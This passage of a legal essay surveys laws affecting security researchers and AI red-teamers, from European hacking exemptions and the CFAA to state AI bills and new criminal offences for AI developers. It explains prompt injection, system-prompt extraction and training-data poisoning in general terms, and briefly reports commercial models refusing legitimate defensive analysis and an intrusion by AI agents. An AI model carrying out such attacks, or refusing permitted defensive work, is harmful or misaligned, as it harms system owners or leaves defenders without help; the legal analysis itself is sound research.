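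If the servers were in Portugal, her position would be much weaker. She would have to notify the person whose data she saw, which could mean using the leaked name to track down a stranger. She must also not breach data protection law, and a strict court might hold that extracting someone else's record does so. If she had started work hoping that the developer would pay her, she would lose the exemption however careful she was afterwards.

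In both countries, it is unclear whether the ban on social engineering covers telling a model a false story, which researchers often do to get it to misbehave. The term normally means deceiving people, so a court should not apply it to a chatbot, but neither list explicitly rules this out.

Many AI services run on servers in other countries, and the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium warns researchers that its procedure protects them only under Belgian law.

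### False claims, deadlines and state agencies

Critics of these exemptions worry that criminals will use them, but a thief could meet all the conditions of article 8-A only by telling the victim, keeping the flaw secret and giving up any profit. The Portuguese law firm VdA, summarising an article by its lawyer Joana Bernardo, described article 8-A as lifting punishment from a hacker who "claims" to be looking for vulnerabilities and meets certain other conditions. The exemption depends mainly on those other conditions, and investigators can check whether a person reported the flaw, how soon, and how much data they copied.

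The difficult case is a thief caught by police within the first 24 hours who says he was about to report. The CCB offers only advice on this. It recommends that researchers identify themselves during the test, for example in a header sent with their web traffic, and report before the owner starts blocking them or an investigation begins.

Dutch courts have had little trouble with false or exaggerated claims. In all three rulings in the prosecutors' annex, the judges accepted the public interest and still convicted the defendant for going too far. Prosecutors chose to bring these cases, though, so they are weak evidence of how often dishonest hackers avoided prosecution by making such claims. There is no well-known example of a criminal escaping through the Belgian exemption since 2023. Portugal's exemption had been in force for only eight months by December 2026, too short a time to judge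 it.

The reporting deadlines are a better objection. A student who finds a flaw on Friday evening and writes to the company on Monday has missed Belgium's first deadline, and may never have heard of the CCB. The CCB also recommends that researchers log what they did and send the logs with their report. It examines compliance together with the public prosecutor's office, so a researcher who has broken a condition will have supplied the evidence. *Positieve uitlokking ethisch hacken*, a Dutch journal article, accepts that the state may encourage responsible disclosure but warns against encouraging people into undesirable and criminal conduct. An exemption with strict conditions could do that if its name makes it sound more permissive than it is.

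In the CCB's defence, the first notice only has to identify the system and describe the problem simply, and a fixed deadline is easier to follow than a duty to report "immediately". A prompt report is also good evidence of honest intent. But these points don't justify denying a careful researcher the whole exemption for reporting late. The Dutch approach handles such mistakes better, because prosecutors weigh a hacker's haste and ignorance of the rules.

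Some researchers also dislike telling a state agency about a flaw before it is fixed, because police and intelligence services can use unpatched flaws to break into computers. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, and Western security firms suspect that Chinese intelligence services benefit from these reports. De Smedt, de France and colleagues (2025) note in the same Chambers guide that the Belgian government's 2025–29 coalition agreement lets law enforcement agencies work with ethical hackers. This work is separate from receiving reports, but it won't reassure anyone who already distrusts reporting flaws to the state.

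Involving an agency is useful because it can press an owner who ignores a report and warn others who use the same product. In the KPN case, tens of millions of people worldwide used the modem, and most were not KPN's customers. The CCB promises to keep a reporter's identity confidential on request, but its procedure contains no promise to keep the technical details from the police or the intelligence services. A legislature could fix this by allowing the agency to use a report only to get the flaw repaired.

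### Two prosecutions without an exemption

In Germany and Malta, researchers who reported a flaw had no exemption to rely on. In 2021 a freelance German programmer was investigating a fault for a retailer that used software from Modern Solution. He found that the program file contained a readable password, which the program used to connect to Modern Solution's database of around 700,000 shoppers' details. He told the company, and a blogger he had contacted published the story. Police later searched his home and took his equipment.

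Section 202a of the German Criminal Code punishes people who obtain data not meant for them by overcoming special protection against unauthorised access. A local court in Jülich at first refused to try a programmer under this section because it did not consider the data properly protected. The regional court in Aachen disagreed and sent the case back. In January 2024 the Jülich court convicted the programmer and fined him €3,000, and the Aachen court upheld the conviction that November. On this reading, a password counts as special protection even if every customer who has the software can find it, so people who expose a company's poor security have very little defence on the ground that the security was poor.

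In Malta, computer science students examined FreeHour, a timetable app popular with students, and found that it exposed users' data. In October 2022 they emailed the owner, gave him three months to fix the flaw and asked whether they might get a reward. Police arrested three of them the following month, strip-searched them and seized their computers. Prosecutors later charged the students and a university lecturer who had advised them. In 2025 the Maltese cabinet recommended a presidential pardon.

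Existing exemptions might not have protected the students in the Maltese case, which campaigners often cite as a reason to adopt one. The students politely asked about a reward after the test, without an earlier agreement. The CCB forbids researchers to seek money for their findings in this way, and Portuguese prosecutors could treat the question as evidence of an economic motive. A better rule would distinguish asking for a reward from demanding one, as extortion law already does. The Modern Solution programmer would also have had difficulty in Portugal, because he was being paid to fix a retailer's software and had not set out to find a security flaw.

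### Promised reforms and the UN convention

Germany's justice ministry published a draft amendment to section 202a in November 2024. Access would no longer be unauthorised if the person intended to find a security flaw and report it to someone able to fix it or to the federal cybersecurity agency, and did only what was necessary to find it. This would have taken such research out of the offence, which is the most protective form of exemption. The draft had no 24-hour deadline and no ban on payment. It also proposed heavier sentences for the most serious hacking.

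Germany's governing coalition collapsed within days, and parliament never voted on the draft. The next government's 2025 coalition agreement again promised legal certainty for security research. As of December 2026, Germany appears not to have passed a law that provides it.

Britain's government has also promised a statutory defence for researchers. On 3 December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said it intended to add one to the Computer Misuse Act for those who "meet certain safeguards", as Infosecurity Magazine reported. He did not say what the safeguards would be, and they will determine how much the defence protects researchers. It would at least give someone prosecuted as Daniel Cuthbert was an argument to make in court. Parliament appears not to have added a defence by December 2026. Ministers are also under pressure to make the law tougher. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push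 for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in July the heads of two policing agencies used the prosecution over an attack on Transport for London to argue for a new kind of order against cybercrime.

International law leaves these choices to each country. The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, requires countries to criminalise intentional access to a computer "without right", though they may limit the offence to people with dishonest intent. Its offence on hacking tools excludes tools intended for authorised testing. The convention's article on prevention encourages governments to recognise the contribution of security researchers, but only as far as domestic law permits, so it gives researchers no defence beyond those in their own country's law.

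Caçador (2026), in *Cooperação para travar o cibercrime*, reported on the European Union's formal accession to the convention in July and named faster cross-border access to electronic evidence as one of its benefits. This could affect a researcher in Belgium who tests a server in a country with no exemption. That country's police may find it easier to request her logs, and the Belgian statute would not protect her if she travelled there.

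## AI testers under laws written for hacking, 2020–2026

Belgium and Portugal wrote their exemptions for people who enter a computer without permission, but someone who tests an AI model usually has permission already. She opens an account, accepts the terms and types a message like any other customer. Even if the model gives an answer it should have withheld, she has used only the access the company gave her.

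An AI tester may also find problems that are not security flaws. A flaw in a server typically lets an outsider read or change data, but a model can fail without a break-in, for example by writing instructions for a weapon or rating job applicants by race. The Justice Department's charging policy and the DMCA exemption both protect testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", so they may not cover a researcher who studies harmful answers.

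Most AI products use filters to check what goes into the model and what comes out, and give the model hidden instructions called a system prompt. A prompt injection is an input that gets the model to act against its designers' instructions. In a direct injection, the tester types the input herself. In an indirect injection, she hides it in a web page or an email, and it takes effect when someone's AI assistant reads it.

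### Eight attacks and two readings of the CFAA

Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, analyzed whether eight kinds of attack on AI systems would violate the CFAA's clause (a)(2), on obtaining information, or clause (a)(5)(A), on sending harmful code. They assumed that the tester was a legitimate user of a paid service, saw only the model's answers, and had agreed to terms based on Google's, which banned reverse engineering and disrupting the service. Courts still disagreed about how to read clause (a)(2), so the paper gave an answer for each reading.

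| Attack | Obtaining information, narrow reading | Obtaining information, broad reading | Sending harmful code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguising an input so that the model misjudges it | No | No | No |
| Working out private details of the training data from the answers | No | Possible | No |
| Working out whether a particular record was in the training data | No | Possible | No |
| Copying the model by collecting its answers | No | Possible | No |
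| Making the model do a task it was not built for | No | Yes | Yes |
| Corrupting the data the model learns from | No | Possible | Yes |
| Tampering with a model that other people download | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Exploiting a bug in the software the model runs on | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Siva Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow reading, and in *Van Buren* it did. They expected this to improve security, because companies that could no longer rely on their terms would have to build better defences. Six of the eight attacks now look lawful under clause (a)(2) if the tester has an account. That could change if courts let written terms close off part of a system, a question *Van Buren* left open.

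### Does a language model have areas?

*Van Buren* also created a difficulty, because its test is whether a user reached an area of the computer that was closed to her. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, three of the four researchers behind the 2020 paper, took up the problem in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024). If a customer's prompt makes a model reveal its system prompt or a piece of its training data, it isn't obvious that she has reached a different area from the box she typed in.

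Albert and colleagues found support in the Supreme Court's opinion for two answers to whether prompt injection violates the CFAA. Some passages describe a person "entering" a forbidden area. On that view, the tester never goes in, like a thief who stands outside a closed door and tricks the person inside into telling him a secret. Other passages refer to obtaining information located in off-limits areas, and then it may not matter how the information got out. They concluded that one could reasonably argue that prompt injection violates the CFAA, even in good-faith testing, but that a court could well read the statute more narrowly.

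Whether a tester has taken something from a forbidden area should probably depend on what the model reveals. When a model composes dangerous instructions on request, no file contained them beforehand, so it is hard to say that the tester took them from such an area. That is easier to say of a system prompt, which is stored text that the company meant to keep private. Training data falls somewhere in between, because training spreads it across billions of numbers, where a single record is hard to locate.

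This matters in Case A, where an outside researcher finds that a deployed model leaks other users' data. If the model fetched a stranger's conversation from a live database, the researcher has obtained a record that was closed to her, and the second reading would make that an offence. If the model memorised the conversation during training, she has a better argument that she committed no offence. She usually can't tell which happened. A tester who gets in with a stolen password can't argue about which areas were open to her, because she had no permission to use the system at all.

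### When a prompt does damage

The 2020 paper treated making a model do an unintended task as damage to the system. On that view, almost any successful attempt to get around a model's safeguards could fall under the clause that prosecutors normally use against viruses. The more careful 2024 paper reasoned that a prompt that only extracts secrets should not violate the damage clauses, because courts have generally held that leaking information isn't damage. An attack is more likely to count if it disrupts the service or changes how the model behaves for other people. In 2011, for example, the Sixth Circuit found that a union's mass calls and emails could have damaged an employer's systems by making them harder to use.

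The later view is more convincing, because a strange answer in the tester's own conversation leaves the system unchanged for everyone else. Someone who plants bad examples in a public model's training data faces much greater legal risk, though prosecutors would still have to prove that she intended the damage. They might also struggle to prove that her examples caused it, because models can develop unexpected behaviour without tampering.

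Indirect injection also makes it less clear who accessed the information. If a researcher hides an instruction in a web page and a stranger's assistant follows it, the stranger has arguably accessed the information without meaning to. Albert and colleagues thought this would limit the researcher's liability. This argument gives less protection in a criminal case, because federal law also punishes a person who wilfully causes someone else to do what would be a crime if she did it herself. Researchers are safest planting the instruction where only their own assistant will read it.

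A tester might also invoke the First Amendment, since many prompts are ordinary English sentences. Courts have accepted that computer code is speech but have let the government regulate what the code does, and a prompt is both a sentence and a command. The closest precedent is the MIT students' subway case. At the 2008 hearing, the second judge doubted that the ban on transmitting a "program, information, code, or command" covered a talk to an audience, because the other words were technical. He never developed the point in a written opinion.

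### Lawsuits over prompts and agents

Companies have been quicker than prosecutors to call prompting a form of hacking. In February 2024, OpenAI told a federal court that the *New York Times* had "hacked" ChatGPT with "deceptive prompts". OpenAI was asking the court to dismiss claims in the newspaper's copyright suit and did not ask it to punish the newspaper under the CFAA.

A year later OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, did bring a CFAA claim. Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reported OpenEvidence's allegation that Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, had used dozens of prompt injection attacks to learn how the system worked. OpenEvidence also accused Pathway of posing as a medical provider in Florida to get around a ban on non-medical use. Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case and alleged that OpenEvidence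 had itself opened accounts on Pathway's service under false pretences, according to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*.

The court never decided the question, because OpenEvidence dropped the case that October. It did so because Doximity, which it was suing separately, had bought Pathway, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) explains. It then settled a second suit, against Veracity Health, leaving only the Doximity suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). Although these were trade-secret disputes between competitors, a researcher who lies about her profession to get an account and then extracts the system prompt has done much the same things, and her good faith would not by itself defeat a civil claim.

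The most important ruling so far concerns AI agents. Perplexity makes a browser whose assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts against Amazon's terms and without identifying itself as an AI agent. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop, reasoning that it needed Amazon's permission even when customers had given theirs.

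On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out that order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that much depended on how the assistant works. It sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, and the user's computer then communicates with Amazon. The court therefore held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person". According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place in September.

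The Ninth Circuit's ruling protects companies that make agents more than people who test with them. If the user is the one who accesses a website, a researcher who sends an agent to probe it is responsible for what the agent does there. The court said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service. But the judges resolved doubts about the statute against Amazon partly because they worried that its theory would expose ordinary users to criminal liability (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). A tester could use the same reasoning to defend prompts sent from an ordinary account.

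The Ninth Circuit reviewed only a preliminary order and limited its holding to the facts before it. Cooley notes that the result could change if an AI company controlled its agent more closely or contacted the website directly from its own servers. A developer that runs an agent on its own machines during a test, with no customer giving instructions, is in a much weaker position than Perplexity.

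### Closed accounts

An AI company can also make a lawful tester's access unauthorized by closing her account. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a website can withdraw a third party's permission even if users have shared their passwords with that party. Access after a cease-and-desist letter was therefore unauthorized, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes. A researcher who loses her account and opens another under a different email address is in a similar position.

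The risk is greater because she can no longer rely on the argument about areas. If she has no permission to use the service at all, obtaining any answer from it may violate clause (a)(2), and the offences of causing damage recklessly or by accident can apply to her. A suspension notice from an automatic filter is less personal than a lawyer's letter, and it is unclear whether a court would give it the same effect.

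Xiao and Sellars (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, judged that researchers now better understood the risks from the CFAA, the DMCA and terms of service, and that some of those risks had become considerably smaller. That seems right for prosecution, but it is less reassuring for someone who needs a company's permission to keep working.

### The 2024 proposal for two safe harbors

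Someone who studies a commercial AI model usually depends on the developer for every test, unlike a researcher who buys a phone and takes it apart. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, examined how seven AI companies used this control over testing. The terms of popular systems, including systems from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Midjourney, prohibited much of what red-teaming requires, such as getting around safeguards.

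Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, and Midjourney had suspended the most. An artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work repeatedly lost access without warning or explanation. Each new account cost money, and the company blocked the credit cards and email addresses the artist had already used. Of the seven companies, only Google and Inflection gave users any reason for enforcement actions, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to let users appeal.

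This evidence was informal, drawn largely from the researchers' own experience and conversations with colleagues. They withheld most details to protect people's identities and did not estimate how many people had lost accounts. They acknowledged that they had missed anyone who never started such research, and that OpenAI often enforced its policy laxly. Still, they described a plausible change in what people studied. Researchers concentrated on OpenAI's widely used models and on Meta's Llama models, which they could download and test without an account. Some chose milder attacks or shared their findings only with friends.

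Several companies already had safe harbors for security research, but these mostly covered traditional flaws such as unauthorized access to an account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues proposed two broader promises that would cover any behaviour a company's usage policy forbids.

Under the legal safe harbor, a company would not sue researchers who followed its disclosure rules. It would treat their work as authorized under the CFAA, make no DMCA claim, and waive any terms that prohibited the research. Researchers would have to test only permitted systems, avoid other people's data, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the only judge of whether they had acted in good faith.

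Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways to run the technical safe harbor, which would protect researchers' accounts. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse, or companies could reinstate suspended researchers after a transparent appeal, ideally with independent review.

They argued that these promises would not help criminals, because protection would depend on a person's conduct. Judging conduct works well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for deciding who keeps an account, because a company that waits to see whether someone is a researcher may already have given a criminal a dangerous answer. Approving researchers in advance deals with this problem but favours people at established institutions. Anyone can appeal, but a researcher may be locked out until the appeal is decided.

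Some testing, such as deliberately generating sexual images of children, is a crime whatever the company promises, and Longpre and colleagues recommended that governments provide their own guidance and protection for such work. More than 350 other people signed an open letter supporting the proposal. The proposal's clearest early result was that OpenAI, after reading a draft, extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", though it remained unclear what that phrase covered.

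### Reporting a flaw that has no patch

In March 2025 Longpre and a larger group of researchers proposed changes to how flaws in general-purpose models are reported. They called for a standard report form, company disclosure programmes that accept more than security flaws, and a central body to pass reports on to every developer affected. The central body addresses a difference between these models and ordinary software. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on its competitors' models too, so a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed.

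The usual 90-day publication deadline also fits AI flaws badly. It is sensible if a vendor can write a patch in that time. An AI developer can block one harmful prompt quickly, but close variants may keep working through several generations of the model. If researchers had to stay silent until the weakness was gone, they might never publish.

HackerOne's AI safe harbor of January 2026 adopted part of this agenda. According to CyberScoop, it draws on the Justice Department's charging policy but also covers AI safety research and unintended behaviour. This is a considerable advance on safe harbors that protect only the search for ways to break in. But it covers only systems the customer controls, which can leave gaps. If a hospital adopts it for a chatbot that runs on another company's model, the hospital can authorize tests of its own service, but it can't stop the model's developer from suspending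 an account or bringing a claim.

Disagreements about good faith are harder to settle too. When organizations and researchers disagree, HackerOne refers them, in its general guidance on safe harbors, to common best practices in security research. Those practices cover what to do with a stranger's medical file, but they are much less helpful on how many dangerous answers a tester should collect to prove her point.

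The developers' own promises remain uneven. In 2026, OpenAI encouraged "responsible vulnerability research and disclosure" on its page for outside researchers and offered rewards, with the detailed rules on a separate page. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered up to $25,000 for a method that reliably defeated safeguards against help with biological weapons, among other dangers. Participants had to apply or be invited. Such programmes give chosen testers clear permission for work that would otherwise break the companies' terms, but they don't protect an outsider who finds the same weakness by chance.

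### The Copyright Office and AI research

A petition filed in 2023 asked the Copyright Office for a DMCA exemption for people who get around digital locks to study bias in generative AI. Its supporters widened the request to research on AI trustworthiness in general. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported protecting good-faith research into harmful AI outputs, whether or not the problem was a security flaw.

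In October 2024 the Register of Copyrights recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress followed her advice. The Register accepted that the research mattered but found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from the ban on bypassing locks, so an exemption would not solve them. Even with an exemption, a company could still close a researcher's account.

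This reasoning was sound about suspensions, because no copyright exemption could prevent them. It was less helpful to a researcher worried about a lawsuit. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), filed four months later, included claims under both the DMCA and the CFAA. It is still uncertain whether a model's safety filter counts as a digital lock under the DMCA.

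A later ruling helps AI testers a little. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (2025) reports that in December 2025 a New York judge held that OpenAI had not violated the ban on bypassing digital locks when it ignored robots.txt, a file listing the pages of a website that automated visitors should leave alone. A clause in a usage policy resembles robots.txt because it forbids conduct without preventing it. A filter that blocks requests is more like a lock, even if a cleverly worded prompt can get past it.

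The Copyright Office opened its next three-yearly review in 2026. Petitions were due by 24 August, and written comments on renewing existing exemptions, including the one for security research, by 28 September. If the office keeps to its usual timetable, new rules will follow in October 2027. Because the Register bases decisions on the evidence people submit, researchers who use AI models to find flaws had a good reason to describe that work in their comments.

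### Ten state bills and a possible side effect

State legislators have placed new duties on the companies that build the most capable models. disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (August 2026) examined ten bills in seven states. Four were already law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills typically require large developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. None of the ten makes security researchers liable or gives them a safe harbor.

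Disclose.io worries about the bills' indirect effect on people who use a model to test something else. Most of the bills list cyberattacks among the catastrophic risks a developer must plan for, so the developer has to track how well its model can hack and add measures to reduce the danger. Those measures may also block legitimate work, because a criminal and a hired tester can type the same request.

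The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned in the January 2025 draft of its voluntary guidance on misuse, NIST AI 800-1, that beneficial and malicious uses of a model "may not be easily distinguished" without more context, as disclose.io reports. NIST still suggested training models to refuse, filtering requests, monitoring accounts and giving "verified organizations and developers" early access to the strongest abilities. It also recommended a safe harbor for outside safety researchers who act in good faith.

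The final step in disclose.io's argument, which it labels an inference, is that state laws will make developers restrict legitimate security work more than they already do. No statute orders a company to filter prompts. California's law and those modelled on it concern incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and no ordinary security test comes close to those thresholds.

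Models already refused some security work before most of these laws existed. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents, commercial models' safeguards blocked its first attempts at analysis, so its staff turned to a model they could run themselves. The incident shows that refusals can obstruct legitimate defenders, but the state laws can't have caused these refusals. The laws are more likely to make developers reluctant to loosen existing filters. One way to test this would be to compare how often models refuse authorized testers' requests before and after the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

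Independent researchers would probably suffer most. They are the least likely to count as a verified organization, and New York's law exempts accredited universities doing AI research from developers' duties but has no similar exemption for individuals. That exemption doesn't decide who gets access to a model, but developers may well use an institutional email address as a simple test of trustworthiness.

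The bills' definitions could reduce this side effect. A Michigan bill covers a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and does not distinguish an intruder from a tester with a signed contract. California's definition requires the model to act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". That excludes a test that a person directs, but an automated scanner that runs overnight with its target's permission could still meet the definition, apart from the damage threshold.

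Connecticut's law, whose rules for these developers took effect on 1 October 2026, has the best wording. Its definition of a cyberattack requires access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that also impairs the integrity or availability of data or a system. A test with the owner's permission is therefore not a cyberattack, and a developer's lawyer can cite the definition if asked why the company allows such requests. disclose.io wants other states to adopt the definition, along with a sentence stating that developers need not restrict authorized research.

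The definition is weaker than a safe harbor because a developer can still refuse the tester. It also relies on the term that has caused trouble in the CFAA since 1986. A model can't easily check whether a user has permission, and the definition doesn't help a researcher who tests a website without asking, however careful she is.

Congress could make these differences between states irrelevant. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers. It contains no provision on security research, so if it became law, Connecticut's definition might lose its force with no federal definition to replace it.

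## The first criminal offences written for AI developers, 2024–2026

The state laws on the largest AI developers rely on civil penalties. Between 2024 and 2026, lawmakers in California, Tennessee, the US Congress, Britain and Italy drafted criminal offences that people could commit by building, training or releasing an AI system. By December 2026, two of these offences had become law, one in Britain and one in Italy.

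### California's perjury clause

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The bill covered only very large models and required their developers to write a safety protocol, test for dangerous capabilities and keep the means to shut a model down. Early versions also required a senior officer to certify the company's compliance every year, under penalty of perjury.

Perjury in California means wilfully stating as true something material that one knows to be false, and it carries two to four years in prison. An officer who honestly misjudged a model's dangers would not have committed perjury, because the clause punished lying about safety work, not doing it badly. Critics described the clause much more broadly, and the start-up investor Y Combinator warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software.

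That was wrong about perjury, but officers had some reason to worry. Methods for testing these models were new, and engineers often disagree about a result. An officer who signed the certificate after reading an engineer's note expressing doubts might have feared that a prosecutor would use it to show she was lying. Because the officer had to vouch for the required tests, the clause gave companies a reason to run them, but also to discourage engineers from sending her their doubts.

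In August 2024 Wiener replaced the criminal penalty with civil ones, but still maintained that opponents had misrepresented the clause. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, mainly because it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them.

The final text of SB 1047 would have required developers to assess a model's dangers before using it, unless the use was solely for training or "reasonable evaluation". Without that exception, a company would have needed to know how dangerous a model was before running the tests needed to find out. An evaluation in an unsealed environment might not have counted as reasonable.

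Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, in September 2025. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were both reasonable and made in good faith, and sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An honest but careless statement can therefore violate SB 53, although it could not have been perjury. New York's RAISE Act also relies on civil penalties.

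### Britain's offence for image generators

Britain's offence targets people who build or adapt AI models to produce sexual images of children. The technology news site DIGIT reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that gets such images taken down, removed 426 AI-generated items between January and October 2025, twice as many as a year earlier.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer one. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence can cover a downloadable model and a website that runs one. The maximum sentence is five years. If a company commits the offence, a director or manager who consented to or connived in it is also guilty.

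The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) describes the offence's targets as models "optimised" to create child sexual abuse material. An ordinary image model probably falls outside the offence, even if someone can get it to produce an illegal image, because nobody made it for that use. A researcher who retrains an ordinary model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed is at greater legal risk, because she has arguably adapted it for that use.

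The fault element depends on the conduct. For making or adapting a generator, the words "for use for creating" suggest that the prosecution must prove the purpose. For possession or supply, defendants must prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. The Act also has defences, which the defendant must prove, for people acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime, for the intelligence agencies, and for people helping the communications regulator Ofcom with online safety. A red-teamer could argue that finding a weakness prevents crime, but this defence would apply only to a charge about the generator, not to one about the images it produced.

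#### Why testing was a crime

Indecent images of children are the greater risk for an ordinary developer. Under the Protection of Children Act 1978, making an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child carries up to ten years in prison. English courts have held that people "make" an image when they knowingly download it or open it on a screen. A tester who gets a model to produce such an image has therefore made one, so she commits the offence when her test succeeds.

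A legitimate reason is a defence to possessing these images but not to making them. The 1978 Act excuses making one if this was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but a developer could not be sure that a court would consider routine product testing necessary. In a memorandum on its amendment, the government concluded that developers could not identify when safeguards failed or check whether a fix had worked.

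#### Authorised testing

Clause 63 of the bill already let the Secretary of State authorise tests for investigating image-generators, according to the memorandum. That suited people examining criminals' tools better than a company checking its own product. In November 2025 the government replaced the clause with a wider power to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to the image offences themselves. The power also covers tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, according to the *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025). Later that month Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, presented it to the House of Lords as a defence for "authorised persons" (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

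Ministers will decide who those persons are. MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) gives the IWF as an example, and DIGIT mentions technology firms as well as charities. The regulations will set the conditions. When the government announced the amendment, it promised to bring together experts to work out how to keep the images secure and protect testers' wellbeing. It does not appear to have made the regulations by December 2026.

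The memorandum describes only a defence, which nobody has to use, although MLex called the change a new obligation on developers. The children's charity NSPCC wanted testing to be compulsory.

The defence excludes anyone ministers have not authorised, such as an independent researcher, a student, or a journalist checking a company's claims. A rule based on conduct is usually fairer than a list of approved people for security research, but a list is easier to justify for these images. Each successful test produces an illegal file that someone could leak or steal, and an abuser could easily claim to be testing. The regulations will work much better if small organisations can apply and ministers have to give reasons for refusing them.

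In late August 2026, the official online text still listed section 72 of the Act as not yet in force. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives 29 June 2026, two months after Royal Assent, as the date the Act took effect, but that date is wrong for section 72.

### Testing for abuse images in the United States

American testers face the same problem without an authorisation scheme. Federal law bans knowingly possessing child pornography, which includes computer-generated images indistinguishable from photographs of a real child. A first offence carries up to ten years in prison. Producing an obscene image of a child carries between five and twenty years, even if no such child exists.

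Neither offence has a general exception for research. People charged with possession have a defence if they had fewer than three images, promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, and let nobody else see them. This protects someone who comes across an image by accident. A red team deliberately sends many prompts, keeps the results and shows them to the engineers who must fix the model, so it would fail every part of the defence. Federal law also protects online services that report abuse images to the national clearinghouse, but that protection covers handling what users upload, not generating new material.

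Developers can still test indirectly by checking separately whether a model produces sexual images of adults and realistic images of children. They can then estimate whether it would combine the two, but they can't confirm the estimate without risking a crime.

A ruling in Wisconsin offers testers very little protection. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children, because the Supreme Court has protected the private possession of obscene material at home since 1969. The government appealed. The judge left the charges of producing and distributing such images in place, and a red team produces images at work and passes them to colleagues.

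In 2025 Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the PROACTIV AI Data Act, which would limit the liability of developers who follow federal guidance on screening their training data for child sexual abuse images. It wouldn't cover testing whether the finished model can generate such images, and Congress appears not to have created an exception for generating them in a test. If a state exempted testers from its own law, they could still be charged under federal law.

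### Italy's crime of leaving out safeguards

Italy has gone furthest towards a general offence of careless AI development. Law 132/2025, passed in September 2025, required the government to create offences for failing to adopt safety measures for AI systems, where the failure causes a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to the security of the State. The law allowed these offences to be intentional or negligent.

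The government did so in Legislative Decree 160/2026, which took effect on 30 September 2026, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). The decree adds article 437-bis to the criminal code, directly after the offence of failing to install equipment that prevents accidents at work.

In *Intelligenza artificiale*, a legal commentary on the draft, Rinaldini (2026) sets out what the prosecution must prove. The accused must have been designing, training, producing, marketing or professionally using a high-risk AI system, and must have left out either technical measures suited to preventing malfunctions or the necessary human oversight. A concrete danger must have followed, but nobody needs to have been hurt.

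"High-risk" has the same meaning as in the European Union's AI Act. It covers safety components of certain regulated products and listed uses in areas such as critical infrastructure, policing, education and recruitment. As Rinaldini points out, an ordinary manufacturer that uses AI to filter job applications may be running a high-risk system. But it is hard to see how errors in filtering applications would endanger anyone's life.

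#### Gross negligence

The intentional offence carries one to five years in prison, or two to eight for the more serious dangers. In the June draft these were dangers to public safety or State security, but NT+ Diritto's summary of the final decree mentions only State security. The negligent offence requires gross negligence. The government took this threshold from a 2017 law on doctors' liability, according to the report accompanying the draft (Senato della Repubblica, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale*, 2026). The government wanted to punish only glaring failures of care because AI technology changes quickly and national, European and international standards overlap.

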